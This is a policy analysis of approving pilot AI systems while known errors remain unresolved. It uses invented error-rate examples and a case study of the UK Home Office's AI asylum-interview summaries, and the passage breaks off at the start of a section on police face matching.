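# Approving pilot AI systems for operational decisions while known test errors remain unresolved

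## The decision: block, delay or approve with safeguards

Tests of an AI system before it is used for real decisions often show errors that remain unresolved, either because the developers cannot find the cause or because the repair would take longer than the organisation wants to wait. The people in charge can then block the system, delay it until someone has resolved the errors, or approve it with safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to limit the harm from remaining errors, such as human review of each output before anyone acts on it, a cap on the number of cases, monitoring, or a right of appeal.

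Much of the experience with this choice comes from government. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) lists uses that auditors from the UK's public spending watchdog have seen in place or under consideration in public bodies. These include fraud detection, document processing, sorting correspondence and facial recognition at passport gates. An error in such a system can lead to a wrong decision about someone's money or freedom of movement.

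### From test to operational deployment

AI systems usually move from a proof of concept to a pilot and then to production. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI transition stages and dimensions*, written for Australian federal agencies, describes a proof of concept as a cheap, short-lived build that tests feasibility, typically on synthetic data. Failure at that stage is acceptable and expected. A pilot puts the tool in front of real users on a limited scale, with live or near-live data and a fixed timeframe. Failure is still possible, but the agency has to control it. In production, the tool is fully integrated into ordinary business, and failures must be rare. The Agency's example is a tool that summarises long policy documents. The builders try it on historical case files, then a small group of officers in one division uses it on redacted real documents, and finally the whole agency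 gets it.

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, divides the path into four parts. It does not have the force of law.

| Phase | Question at the gate | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Is the use case valid, and can the team identify the risk? | Proceed, pivot, stop |
| Managed beta | Can the service work safely with limited users under controlled conditions? | Proceed, remediate, pause |
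| Beta | Can it work safely with real users? | Proceed, remediate, pause |
| Live | Can it run safely at scale, even when the AI degrades, fails or changes? | Go live, limited live, delay, reassess |

Most options in the right-hand column are forms of delay, and "limited live" is approval with a safeguard. "Stop" appears only at the pilot gate.

The word "pilot" means different things in Britain and Australia. In Britain it is mostly a prototype exercise, while in Australia it already involves staff or citizens. In general, a pilot is a trial, limited in scale and time, that an organisation runs to decide whether to use a system more widely. For the people affected, the important distinction is whether anyone acts on the system's output. Once the output feeds into real decisions about people or property, the system is in operational deployment, even if the pilot is still under way. An organisation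 that wants evidence without this exposure can choose parallel running, in which the new system works beside the existing process and staff compare the two, but only the existing process's answer takes effect.

Pilots also tend to become permanent. The National Audit Office counts "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls, and suggests that audit committees ask early how the organisation will decide whether to stop, scale or redesign a pilot, and on what evidence.

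### Who signs, and what they read

In CDDO's model, a single named official, the senior responsible owner, is accountable for the go-live decision. The service's product owner does the preparatory work and consults a departmental assurance board. CDDO also lists approving go-live among the board's tasks, which leaves some doubt about who can refuse. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) splits the work further in its guidance on impact assessments, with one officer completing the assessment and another approving it, including the risk ratings. Agencies also record who has the authority to stop the system if harm is imminent, and the DTA advises them to divide these roles among several people where possible.

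What the signatory reads is a test report. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK departments, describes what the testing phase should produce:

- test coverage, meaning how many of the planned scenarios or rules the testers exercised;
- a result for each quality attribute (accuracy, speed, security, fairness and others) against the target for it;
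- feedback from trial users;
- a count of defects by severity;
- a recommendation, which takes one of three forms: proceed, proceed with a few conditions, or not ready.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), also advises evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error. An accuracy of 91% is less certain when measured on fifty cases than on 5,000.

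The results also need something to stand against. A suitability threshold is the condition a system must meet before anyone may use it, and it can be a number, a completed procedure or an official's judgement. CDDO sets numbers. For systems that bear on eligibility or triage, its floor is 92% accuracy, with a gap of no more than five percentage points between protected groups. A service below the floor must pause. A department may relax the figures only with the approval of a governance board, which amounts to a waiver, that is, formal permission to use a system without meeting a required condition. (Binding rules in other jurisdictions set thresholds of their own.)

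Official guidance differs on unresolved errors. Boban requires teams to address any ethical or safety issue or, if they cannot fix it, to have the governing body explicitly accept it. If a disparity between groups remains, someone should sign it off with reasons. The Australian Department of Finance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* sets a stricter policy. Finance does not approve a use that still carries medium or high risk after safeguards, and it defers deployment if the remaining risk is uncertain or poorly understood. A British department could therefore deploy a system with an unexplained error if the error was signed off, whereas Finance would have grounds to defer deployment because the error was unexplained.

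### Error rates and error patterns

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. A reported error rate of 9%, for example, could describe either system. The difference matters to the approving official because it determines which safeguards can work.

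If the errors occur at random, the known error rate describes most of the risk, because every case is equally likely to be wrong. The organisation can measure that rate from a random sample and budget for checks and compensation. However, it cannot target the checks, because nothing identifies the faulty cases in advance.

Errors form a pattern when they cluster in certain groups, inputs or conditions. When testers know the cause, they can usually keep the affected cases away from the system. For example, if a document reader fails on handwritten dates, staff can process all handwritten forms manually. After a repair, testers can run those forms again to check whether it worked.

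Some technical research examines error patterns that have no known cause. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, defines an "error slice" as a coherent subset of the data on which a model consistently underperforms, so that the error rate is far higher among cases with some attribute than among cases without it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes formally how a model can have a low average error over the whole population and still do badly in a slice. A high error rate in a subgroup does not necessarily indicate a systematic failure, so the method in *GH-ESD* (2025) keeps a suspected pattern only if errors become more likely the more strongly a case fits the pattern's description. One version requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance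 at the 5% level. Passing such a test makes the pattern more likely to be real, but its cause may remain unknown.

Safeguards are least effective when the cause of the errors is unknown. Testers may see, for example, that older files fail more often, but be unable to tell whether the reason is the age of the paper, the scanner, the vocabulary or the office that wrote them. They then cannot identify the affected cases well enough to divert them, and reviewers do not know which outputs to check more closely. If the developers change something and the errors drop, nobody can be sure that the change removed the cause, and new inputs may bring the failure back in another place. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), on military systems, contrasts machinery, which typically fails in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI, whose failures can depend on context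 and are hard to anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues even prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Whether that preference is right in a given case must depend on how rare and how serious the unpredictable failures are.

### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system reports a match or flags a case. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (cases wrongly flagged or people wrongly matched) but makes the system miss more true cases.

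In an invented example, a fraud screen checks 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. At a low threshold it flags 500 claims, 150 of them fraudulent, so it misses 50 frauds and flags 350 honest claimants. Those 350 are under 4% of all honest claimants, but they make up 70% of the flags. At a higher threshold the screen flags 200 claims, 110 of them fraudulent, which reduces false positives to 90 but raises missed frauds to 90. The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so it can't be made on technical grounds alone.

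A threshold is also useful only if the scores carry information. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration (outputs with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time) from discrimination (right outputs get higher scores than wrong ones). Without discrimination, no threshold will sort good outputs from bad. Both properties can hold on average but fail within a group, and if the honest members of one group tend to score high, a single threshold will produce more false positives among them than among everyone else.

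### The case for approval and the case against

Supporters of approval with safeguards argue first that delay causes harm. According to the National Audit Office, the UK government is interested in AI partly because it hopes to cope with rising demand and limited capacity. A claimant who waits months for money they are owed is harmed too. CDDO describes the most common failure in departments as "not deploying at all, because no one is sure what 'good enough' looks like", though it gives no figures. Supporters add that AI should be compared with the existing process, which also makes errors. SNAP, the US food assistance programme, already has payment errors, for example. In the simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), AI checks combined with ordinary review brought between 24 and 27 jurisdictions to the target, depending on how well the AI detected errors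 and how well people corrected them. Some errors also come to light only in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), by Rao, Keller and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, explains that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Supporters therefore expect to learn more from a small, monitored deployment than from a longer delay.

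Opponents doubt that the safeguards work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, traces this doubt to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways, a task they are badly suited to. A plan that assumes how many errors reviewers will catch, instead of measuring it, has not shown that human review works. Rao and colleagues found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are still at an early stage, which weakens the argument for learning from a system in use. Opponents also object that, unlike patients in a drug trial, claimants whose files enter a pilot have usually not agreed to the risk and cannot take their claims elsewhere. Finally, a system in use is hard to withdraw, because after a few years the process it replaced may no longer exist. Boban warns that staff relied on to step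 in when the system fails may lose the skills to do so, and the National Audit Office adds the loss of institutional knowledge and growing dependence on outside suppliers.

### Counting the errors that remain

A good part of this dispute turns on quantities. Naito writes the number of undetected errors as volume times the probability of an error times the probability that nobody detects it. For a department's caseload:

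**errors left after review = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that human review both finds and corrects. A reviewer who notices 80% of errors and corrects 80% of those has a catch rate of 64%.

In this invented example, a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, each from a different person. Its existing process gets 4% of them wrong, or 400. A new AI system gets 9% wrong, or 900, but reviewers check every output and catch 60% of the errors, leaving 360. The office ends up with 40 fewer wrong decisions, even though the AI system alone makes more than twice as many errors as the existing process. If reviewers caught only 55% of the errors, 405 would remain, slightly more than under the existing process.

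We assume that 600 of the 900 errors fall on a group of 1,000 people, that the old errors fell evenly on everyone, and that reviewers catch 60% of errors everywhere.

| | Claims | Wrong under existing process | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 600 (60%) | 240 (24%) |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 360 (4%) | 300 (3.3%) | 120 (1.3%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 900 (9%) | 360 (3.6%) |

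After review, 24% of the group still receive a wrong decision, six times the old rate. Total errors fall by 40 because the majority has 240 fewer and the group has 200 more. Someone who counts only the total will approve the system, while someone who thinks no group should bear six times its former risk for the benefit of the rest will refuse. The formula doesn't settle which of them is right. To return the group to its old 4% error rate, reviewers would have to catch 93% of its errors. They may well catch fewer than the 60% assumed here, because an unexplained pattern gives them no cue. If they caught only 40%, 360 members of the group would get wrong decisions and total errors would rise to 480, more than before the system was introduced.

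If the office knows who belongs to the group, it can do better than any of these options by leaving those 1,000 claims with the existing process and using the AI system for the other 9,000. Then 40 + 120 = 160 errors remain, fewer than half as many as either process would leave on its own. This is also an argument for a delay, if the delay is long enough to find out which claims belong to the group. CDDO's floors would stop the system at the outset, since its 91% accuracy is just short of 92% and the gap between the group and everyone else is about 57 points. But the test for gaps covers protected groups, such as those defined by age or sex, so it would miss a group whose only common feature is that the same office scanned their papers.

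A higher caseload can also undo the result. In Naito's model, review works only while reviewers have enough hours to give every output the time it needs. Beyond that point, some outputs go unread or each gets less attention. If the invented office's caseload doubled to 20,000 and the reviewers could still reach only 10,000, the share of all errors caught would drop to 30% and 1,260 errors would remain, compared with 800 at the old error rate of 4%. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but he cites supporting evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity. He also notes that an institution observes only the errors it catches. In the original example, the office would have a record of 540 errors but not the other 360.

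### What a small pilot can miss

Whether a pilot can find such a group before the system goes into general use depends on how many of the group's cases it contains. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives an upper bound on the true rate of harm for medical trials in which no patient suffers that harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance equal to some small α and solving for p gives the upper bound, 1 − α^(1/n). With ten cases and α at 5%, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten of the group's cases without an error are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about one in four.

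A pilot of 100 claims in the invented office would include about ten from the group. The group's error rate after review is 24%, but in about 6% of such pilots all ten final decisions would be correct, so a team that looked only at final decisions would find no errors in the group. Errors before review would be much easier to notice, at around six in the ten, but only if someone had recorded the attribute that sets the group apart. Without that record, the team would see nine errors in 100 claims and report a 9% error rate. If the group made up only 1% of claimants, more than a third of 100-claim pilots would include none of its members.

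Real assurance requires large samples. To show that the group's error rate is below the old 4%, the office would need 74 of the group's claims without one error, which means about 740 claims in a random pilot. For a rate below 0.1%, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives about 2,995 error-free cases, as an illustration, not a standard. Drug safety specialists use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n cases without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is roughly 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* extends the rule to subgroups by age and gender, where n is the size of the subgroup, not of the whole trial. Checking many groups raises the requirement further, because each additional group increases the chance of a false reassurance. If the office divided its 5% allowance for false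 reassurance equally among twenty groups, it would need 147 error-free claims from each.

All these figures assume independent cases. The office learns less from ten claims scanned on one machine at one branch than from ten claims from ten branches, and pilots tend to run in one place. Small trials can still be enough for coarse questions. In Carter and Woolson's example, if seven patients have no hearing loss, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that a treatment's rate is below the 31% seen with the standard drug. An office that already suspects a particular group can likewise draw its 74 claims directly from that group. For a group that nobody has thought of, the office has to wait until enough of its claims come in, either during a long parallel run or in operational deployment.

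## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides who gets asylum in the UK. In 2024 it piloted two AI tools meant to save caseworkers time. Its specialists rejected 9% of the interview summaries that one tool produced, and the published evaluation did not explain the errors. In April 2026 the Home Office gave that tool to all its asylum caseworkers without the specialist check that had caught the errors in the pilot.

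### What the tools produce

A caseworker deciding an asylum claim has to weigh the claimant's account against evidence about the country they fled. The account comes mainly from an interview of about two hours, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) uses a large language model to condense the transcript into a short document, which helps the caseworker refamiliarise themselves with the case before deciding it. Caseworkers can also type a question into the Asylum Policy Search tool (APS), which finds and summarises relevant material in the Home Office's country policy notes and its replies to requests for country information.

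Both tools write new text for the caseworker to read, but neither proposes a decision. A summary can contain a statement the claimant never made, or leave out one that matters. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that the search tool has a further weakness because it summarises country policy notes, which are already summaries and are slow to be updated. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, campaigns against both tools, and much of what the public knows about their use comes from its requests for information.

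Omissions are the harder kind of error to find. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that a reader can only notice a missing fact if they already know it should be there. The claimant would know, and can correct the record of the interview, but never sees the summary. The summaries in the Home Office pilot also lacked references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the transcript for its source.

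### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two of its decision-making units, a different pair for each.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
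| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Evidence on accuracy | Specialists checked every summary | Users' opinions |

The 23-minute saving cut transcript review time by 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The Home Office warned that the results might not hold elsewhere, because caseworkers logged their own cases and it picked units that were available.

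Technical specialists, who check the quality of asylum casework, reviewed each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The Home Office did not say how many summaries were removed, but with 334 logged cases the number was probably about 30. Because of this review, the pilot did not test what happens when caseworkers receive unchecked summaries.

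This limits what the pilot can show about the quality of decisions. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from both groups on Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. Similar shares passed, and the reviewers blamed none of the failures on the tool. But caseworkers never saw the worst summaries, so those summaries could not have caused a failure. For the same reason, the pilot does not show how often caseworkers would catch such errors.

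The quality comparison was also too imprecise to detect a moderate effect. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, says that routine quality checks rated 51% of asylum decisions satisfactory in the year to March 2025. At that pass rate, even if reviewers had scored every logged case in the ACS pilot, chance could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points between the two groups. The scoring was also unreliable. When senior caseworkers reviewed the specialists' quality checks of decisions from that year, they found only 28% of the checks satisfactory.

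Users were mostly favourable. In the survey after the first phase, 77% said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would have gone on using it, although only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. These percentages look firmer than they are, since only 26 people answered, and 23% of 26 is six people. After the second phase just six of the 45 users replied, and the Home Office left their answers out. It did interview 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. (Whether people can tell when a machine's output has influenced them is a question for experiments, not interviews.)

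There was even less evidence on APS. Users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident it represented the policy notes accurately, while 5% were not. Nobody reported an independent count of its mistakes. Users could easily be confident in a tool that leaves out a paragraph about one region of a country.

The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but said the numbers were too small to test other characteristics fully and that it needed a larger sample to judge value for money. Its first recommendation was that limitations "identified in the evaluation should be addressed before a full rollout". It also recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages, with attention to differences between groups of cases, and a full evaluation after deployment.

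The 23-minute saving counts caseworkers' time but not specialists' time. A specialist has to read the transcript to find out whether a summary has left something out, which takes about 72 minutes at the comparison group's pace, three times what the summary saves. Checking every summary in full would probably have cancelled the benefit, so the Home Office would have had difficulty keeping the safeguard that made the pilot safe.

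### From pilot to full use

All asylum caseworkers received APS in July 2025. Ministers were still relying on the ACS pilot shortly before that tool's launch. On 20 April 2026 the minister responsible answered a member of Parliament's question about the accuracy of the tools (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). He cited the 9% and 23% figures, and said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods and that ACS was not yet in operational use. On the same day a junior minister told Parliament that the full rollout of ACS was due that month (Tapp 2026, *Asylum*).

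The accuracy figures were then about 18 months old and came from a trial in which specialists screened everything. The Home Office may have improved the tool since the trial. But as Illingworth notes, it published neither an evaluation of the rollout nor the model's prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed its own first recommendation.

The Home Office had approved the tool with different safeguards from the pilot's. Under the main one, caseworkers must read all the evidence in a claim before deciding it, and regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document, according to ministers' answers republished in *Asylum* on the website Parallel Parliament. Caseworkers can report faults to an inbox. Specialists also check a small number of summaries, and their results are the only published measure of how the tool performs in general use.

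### What the 2026 sample can show

The specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first assessment, and that 30 of the 56 summaries that went to a second assessment failed it. Illingworth reports 139 passes and 45 failures at the first assessment, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. Open Rights Group divides the 30 second-stage failures by all 203 summaries to get 15%, and calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

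That comparison needs care because the two groups of specialists may have been looking for different things. In the pilot, a summary failed if it was inaccurate or missing information. Open Rights Group thought the later procedure unclear, but the Home Office had explained part of it in September 2026, in a reply to a freedom of information request that Illingworth quotes. A summary now fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make it fail.

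Under the new standard, an accurate but badly organised summary that might have passed in the pilot could fail. A summary that omits a key event might have failed in the pilot but could now pass, unless the specialist also finds it useless for orientation. The published material does not show which change has the larger effect.

Not knowing how the specialists chose the 203 summaries is a bigger gap. If they picked them at random, the true failure rate at the first assessment was probably between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. The 15% rate has a range of roughly 11% to 20%, which is only marginally distinguishable from 9% because the pilot produced so few summaries. If the specialists concentrated on difficult interviews or on summaries that someone had complained about, both rates are too high to represent all summaries. If they drew mostly on a few experienced units, the rates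 could be too low.

Specialists sent a summary for a second assessment only if it had failed or somebody had flagged it. Of the 56 they sent, 26 then passed, so the two assessments often gave different results for the same text. The second assessment could clear false alarms, but it could not find errors in the 139 summaries that passed the first time, because nobody checked those again. The true error rate could therefore be higher than 15%.

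The sample's small share of all summaries hardly matters for estimating the overall failure rate, because a random sample of 203 is about as informative for 20,000 summaries as for 70,000. Critics have nonetheless emphasized the share, which Open Rights Group's October 2026 report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, puts at 0.3%. That figure relies on an estimated total. Illingworth explains that the Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months, but it has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. The true number may be much lower, since fewer than 50,000 people in all were waiting for a first decision in November 2025.

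The small sample does make it hard to find patterns in the errors. If a nationality accounts for 5% of claims, a random sample of 203 would include about ten of its summaries, too few to show anything but a gross failure. The Home Office would also need to know which claimants belong to which group. Tuckett found that the department had still not carried out a 2023 recommendation to collect data routinely on vulnerability and protected characteristics, and had extended the deadline to the end of March 2026. Unless it met that deadline, it launched the tool without the data needed to check whether errors are more common in particular groups.

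The small share also matters to claimants. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, but in general use nearly all summaries go to caseworkers unchecked. If the 15% figure is about right, caseworkers will receive about 1,500 unfit summaries for every 10,000 the tool writes. Even at the pilot's rate, they would receive about 900.

### Whether the caseworker's reading is enough

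An unfit summary does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision. In a further answer in June 2026, Norris told Parliament that AI does not make decisions on asylum applications and that the Home Office uses the tools on the "human in the loop" principle. If caseworkers read the whole transcript carefully, most errors in the summary should do no harm, and the share of decisions that are wrong because of a summary could be far below 15%.

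Illingworth objects that ministers' claim that the tool saves 23 minutes is hard to reconcile with their assurance that caseworkers still read everything. The pilot measured the 23 minutes as time saved reading transcripts, so he argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This may be slightly overstated. In Tuckett's survey of 252 caseworkers, 73% said that their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same officer normally holds the interview and then decides the claim. An officer who has already heard the account may need only a reminder, and can check the summary against memory. Still, the tool saves time because officers spend a third less time on the one document that could expose its errors, and an officer who decides a claim based on a colleague's interview has no memory of the interview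 to check the summary against.

The official checks do not test whether the summaries are accurate. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) observe that no rule requires caseworkers to compare the AI's text with its source. A quality reviewer may ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but not whether the summary was right. According to Illingworth, the only mandatory quality check does not cover the summary. The inbox for reporting faults received seven reports in four months. If even 1% of 20,000 summaries were unfit, there were 200 to report, and caseworkers must have either missed most of them or not reported them.

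Appeals could have revealed omissions later, since a tribunal may uncover a fact that the summary left out. However, when Tuckett's inspectors visited in October 2025, the Home Office had been unable to send appeal outcomes back to its decision-making units since changing its casework system. It expected to fix this by the end of that year.

Even less information is available about APS. In April 2026 ministers said that specialists and the Home Office's country information team were still testing it. By August a new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Tuckett's inspectors found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". His survey covered all AI tools together. Of the 138 caseworkers who gave an opinion on accuracy, 52% agreed that the tools provided accurate and relevant information and 15%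 disagreed.

### The argument from the backlog

At the end of 2023, the Home Office had 97,787 asylum cases waiting for a first decision. People in that queue cannot settle, and many live in hotels at public expense. Together, the two tools were expected to save a caseworker an hour on each case. Even *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a critical legal opinion written for Open Rights Group, accepts that speed and efficiency are good aims and are becoming "administratively essential".

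The existing process was also poor. By Tuckett's count, quality reviewers in the year to October 2025 found 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory, 40% unsatisfactory but with probably the right outcome, and 6% unsatisfactory and probably wrong. Separately, that summer, a Home Office team looked at 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 rested on insufficient evidence. A decision to reject a tool because 15% or 22% of its summaries are unfit should take into account how often the human process falls short.

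But the comparison supports the tool less than it might seem to. In the invented benefits office, the AI system took over the decision, so its errors replaced the old ones. ACS leaves in place everything that Tuckett blamed for poor decisions: hurried recruitment, compressed training, interviews cut short and a management focus on output. If an officer failed to ask about a material fact, it will be missing from the transcript and any summary, and the summary will add its own errors. A good summary might help an inexperienced caseworker see what matters, which would reduce the old errors. The pilot found no sign of this, although it could have missed a moderate improvement as easily as a moderate harm.

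The backlog had also shrunk before the Home Office launched ACS. It fell to about 58,500 cases in October 2025 and below 50,000 in November, a level the Home Office considers normal for a working system. When it launched the tool five months later, the pressure that might have excused a hurried approval was lower than it had been for years. Tuckett thinks the quality of decisions suffered during the earlier reduction. Over a similar period, new appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to over 29,000 in 2023–24, though he did not establish how many of these came from poor decisions. To the extent that they did, haste had only moved people from the asylum queue to the appeals queue, and an extra wrong refusal can easily take more official time than many summaries save.

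Much depends on how caseworkers use the time saved. They probably spend it on the next case rather than on checking the summary or on the hard parts of the claim. Tuckett found that 84% of the caseworkers he surveyed said senior managers put quantity first, that managers raised output targets in July 2025, and that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year.

The Home Office could take one argument for approval from Tuckett's report. His inspectors found that staff had broken the rules by using general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, in asylum interviews and decision letters. Caseworkers may therefore still use AI if the Home Office blocks an official tool. With an approved tool, the department can at least sample the output and correct it, though the benefit depends on how well it samples.

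### Whether decisions became faster

Open Rights Group disputes that the tools have delivered the speed ministers promised. Its analysis of Home Office data, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, found that the average monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The mean time between interview and decision rose by 29%.

These figures do not show that ACS slowed the service down. A smaller backlog leaves fewer cases to decide, staff were leaving in large numbers, and managers may have started to put more weight on quality after the inspection. A saving of minutes is also unlikely to show up in the time from interview to decision, because a file usually spends most of that time waiting. The pilot showed that caseworkers got through transcripts more quickly, but it did not show that claimants got decisions sooner, so the Home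 Office cannot conclude that ACS sped the service up either.

A staggered rollout could have settled the question. If half of the decision-making units had received ACS in April and the rest six months later, the Home Office could have compared the two groups on speed, quality scores and successful appeals while other changes affected both. Instead, it gave everyone the tool at once. That leaves only a before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the tool's effect from those other changes, so both sides can interpret it as they like.

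### The rules and outside scrutiny

Britain has no statute on government use of AI, but it has official guidance, the AI Playbook for the UK Government, published in February 2025. The joint legal opinion for Open Rights Group, published in March 2026, treats the Playbook as the government's own standard for judging its AI. Under the Playbook, departments should, among other things, know a system's limitations, keep meaningful human control at the right stage, be open and collaborative, and have the right assurance in place.

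The lawyers concluded that the Home Office was not following the Playbook in significant respects, or that there were serious concerns that it was not. They objected that it had never publicly defined accuracy or said how good a summary must be to be suitable for use. They could not tell whether the 9% were inventions by the model or ordinary summarising mistakes, and they criticised the Home Office for measuring APS by its users' confidence instead of its errors. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office later confirmed to Parliament that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots came before the Playbook, but both rollouts came after it.

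The Playbook is not binding law, so the opinion also relies on general legal duties. According to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, the opinion describes the failure to tell claimants about the AI as "likely to be unlawful" on grounds of procedural fairness. It also says that a summary may breach data protection law if it misstates someone's personal details and they have no opportunity to correct it. An opponent of the tools commissioned the opinion, and a court might disagree with it. Whatever the law requires, showing the summary to claimants or their representatives would let the people best placed to spot an omission check it, and would cost far less than an hour of a specialist's time. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants that it has used AI on their claim.

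The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard separately requires departments to declare the automated tools they use in a public register. Illingworth found one Home Office entry, about visitor visas, and none for the asylum tools, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered summarisation tools. The Home Office replied that development had begun before the standard became mandatory and that it was completing the records retrospectively. That may explain a late entry, but by October 2026 caseworkers had been using APS for over a year.

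The Home Office has not published the equality assessments it says it carried out for both tools, and it redacted parts of the data protection assessments it released. It also refused a request for more detail on how it had evaluated the pilots. The Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), accepting that the material concerned the making of government policy and that others had supplied some of it in confidence.

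The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is an odd reason for not auditing a tool that every caseworker already has. The borders inspector could examine the tools, since his legal remit includes decision-making procedures and the Home Secretary can ask him to report on a particular matter. His inspection report on asylum casework had only one paragraph on AI, and his inspectors had finished their fieldwork before ACS went into general use. Open Rights Group said in its October report that no independent inspection of the tools had taken place, and called on the Home Office to request one.

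## Face matching in the UK Police National Database

The Home Office piloted its asylum summaries before giving them to every caseworker, but police had used the face search in the Police National Database (PND) for about a decade before it was independently tested. The tests found that false positives were concentrated among Black and Asian people, women and people under 42. Forces across the country were already using the tool, so police leaders had to decide whether to restrict it. They did so in the autumn of 2024 but lifted the restriction a month later.

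### How a search works

Police use the search when they have a picture (the probe image) of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, an officer can compare it with about 19 million custody images, which are photographs police took of people detained at a police station. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The technique is called retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that scan passers-by.

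The software scores each custody image for its similarity to the probe and lists the best matches as candidates. If the police set a score threshold, the list includes only images that score above it, so a search can return no candidates. Without a threshold, every search returns candidates, even if the person in the probe has never been photographed in custody.

A trained operator then compares the listed candidates with the probe by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who looks again and considers the other evidence. The Home Office classes a match as intelligence, not evidence, and requires officers to corroborate it before acting on it.

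A false positive harms someone in the database rather than the person in the probe image. The person harmed may not have been convicted of anything, since police photograph people when they detain them. If both checkers accept the wrong candidate, that candidate can become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

### The laboratory test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that the PND uses, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. For the tests, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL photographed 401 volunteers, most of them from acting and extras agencies and the rest police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

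In 3,513 of the searches, the gallery contained a photograph of the volunteer. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned that photograph. In another 3,914 searches, the gallery had no photograph of the volunteer, so any candidate above the threshold was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one such candidate.

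| Score threshold | True match returned | False positives, all | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
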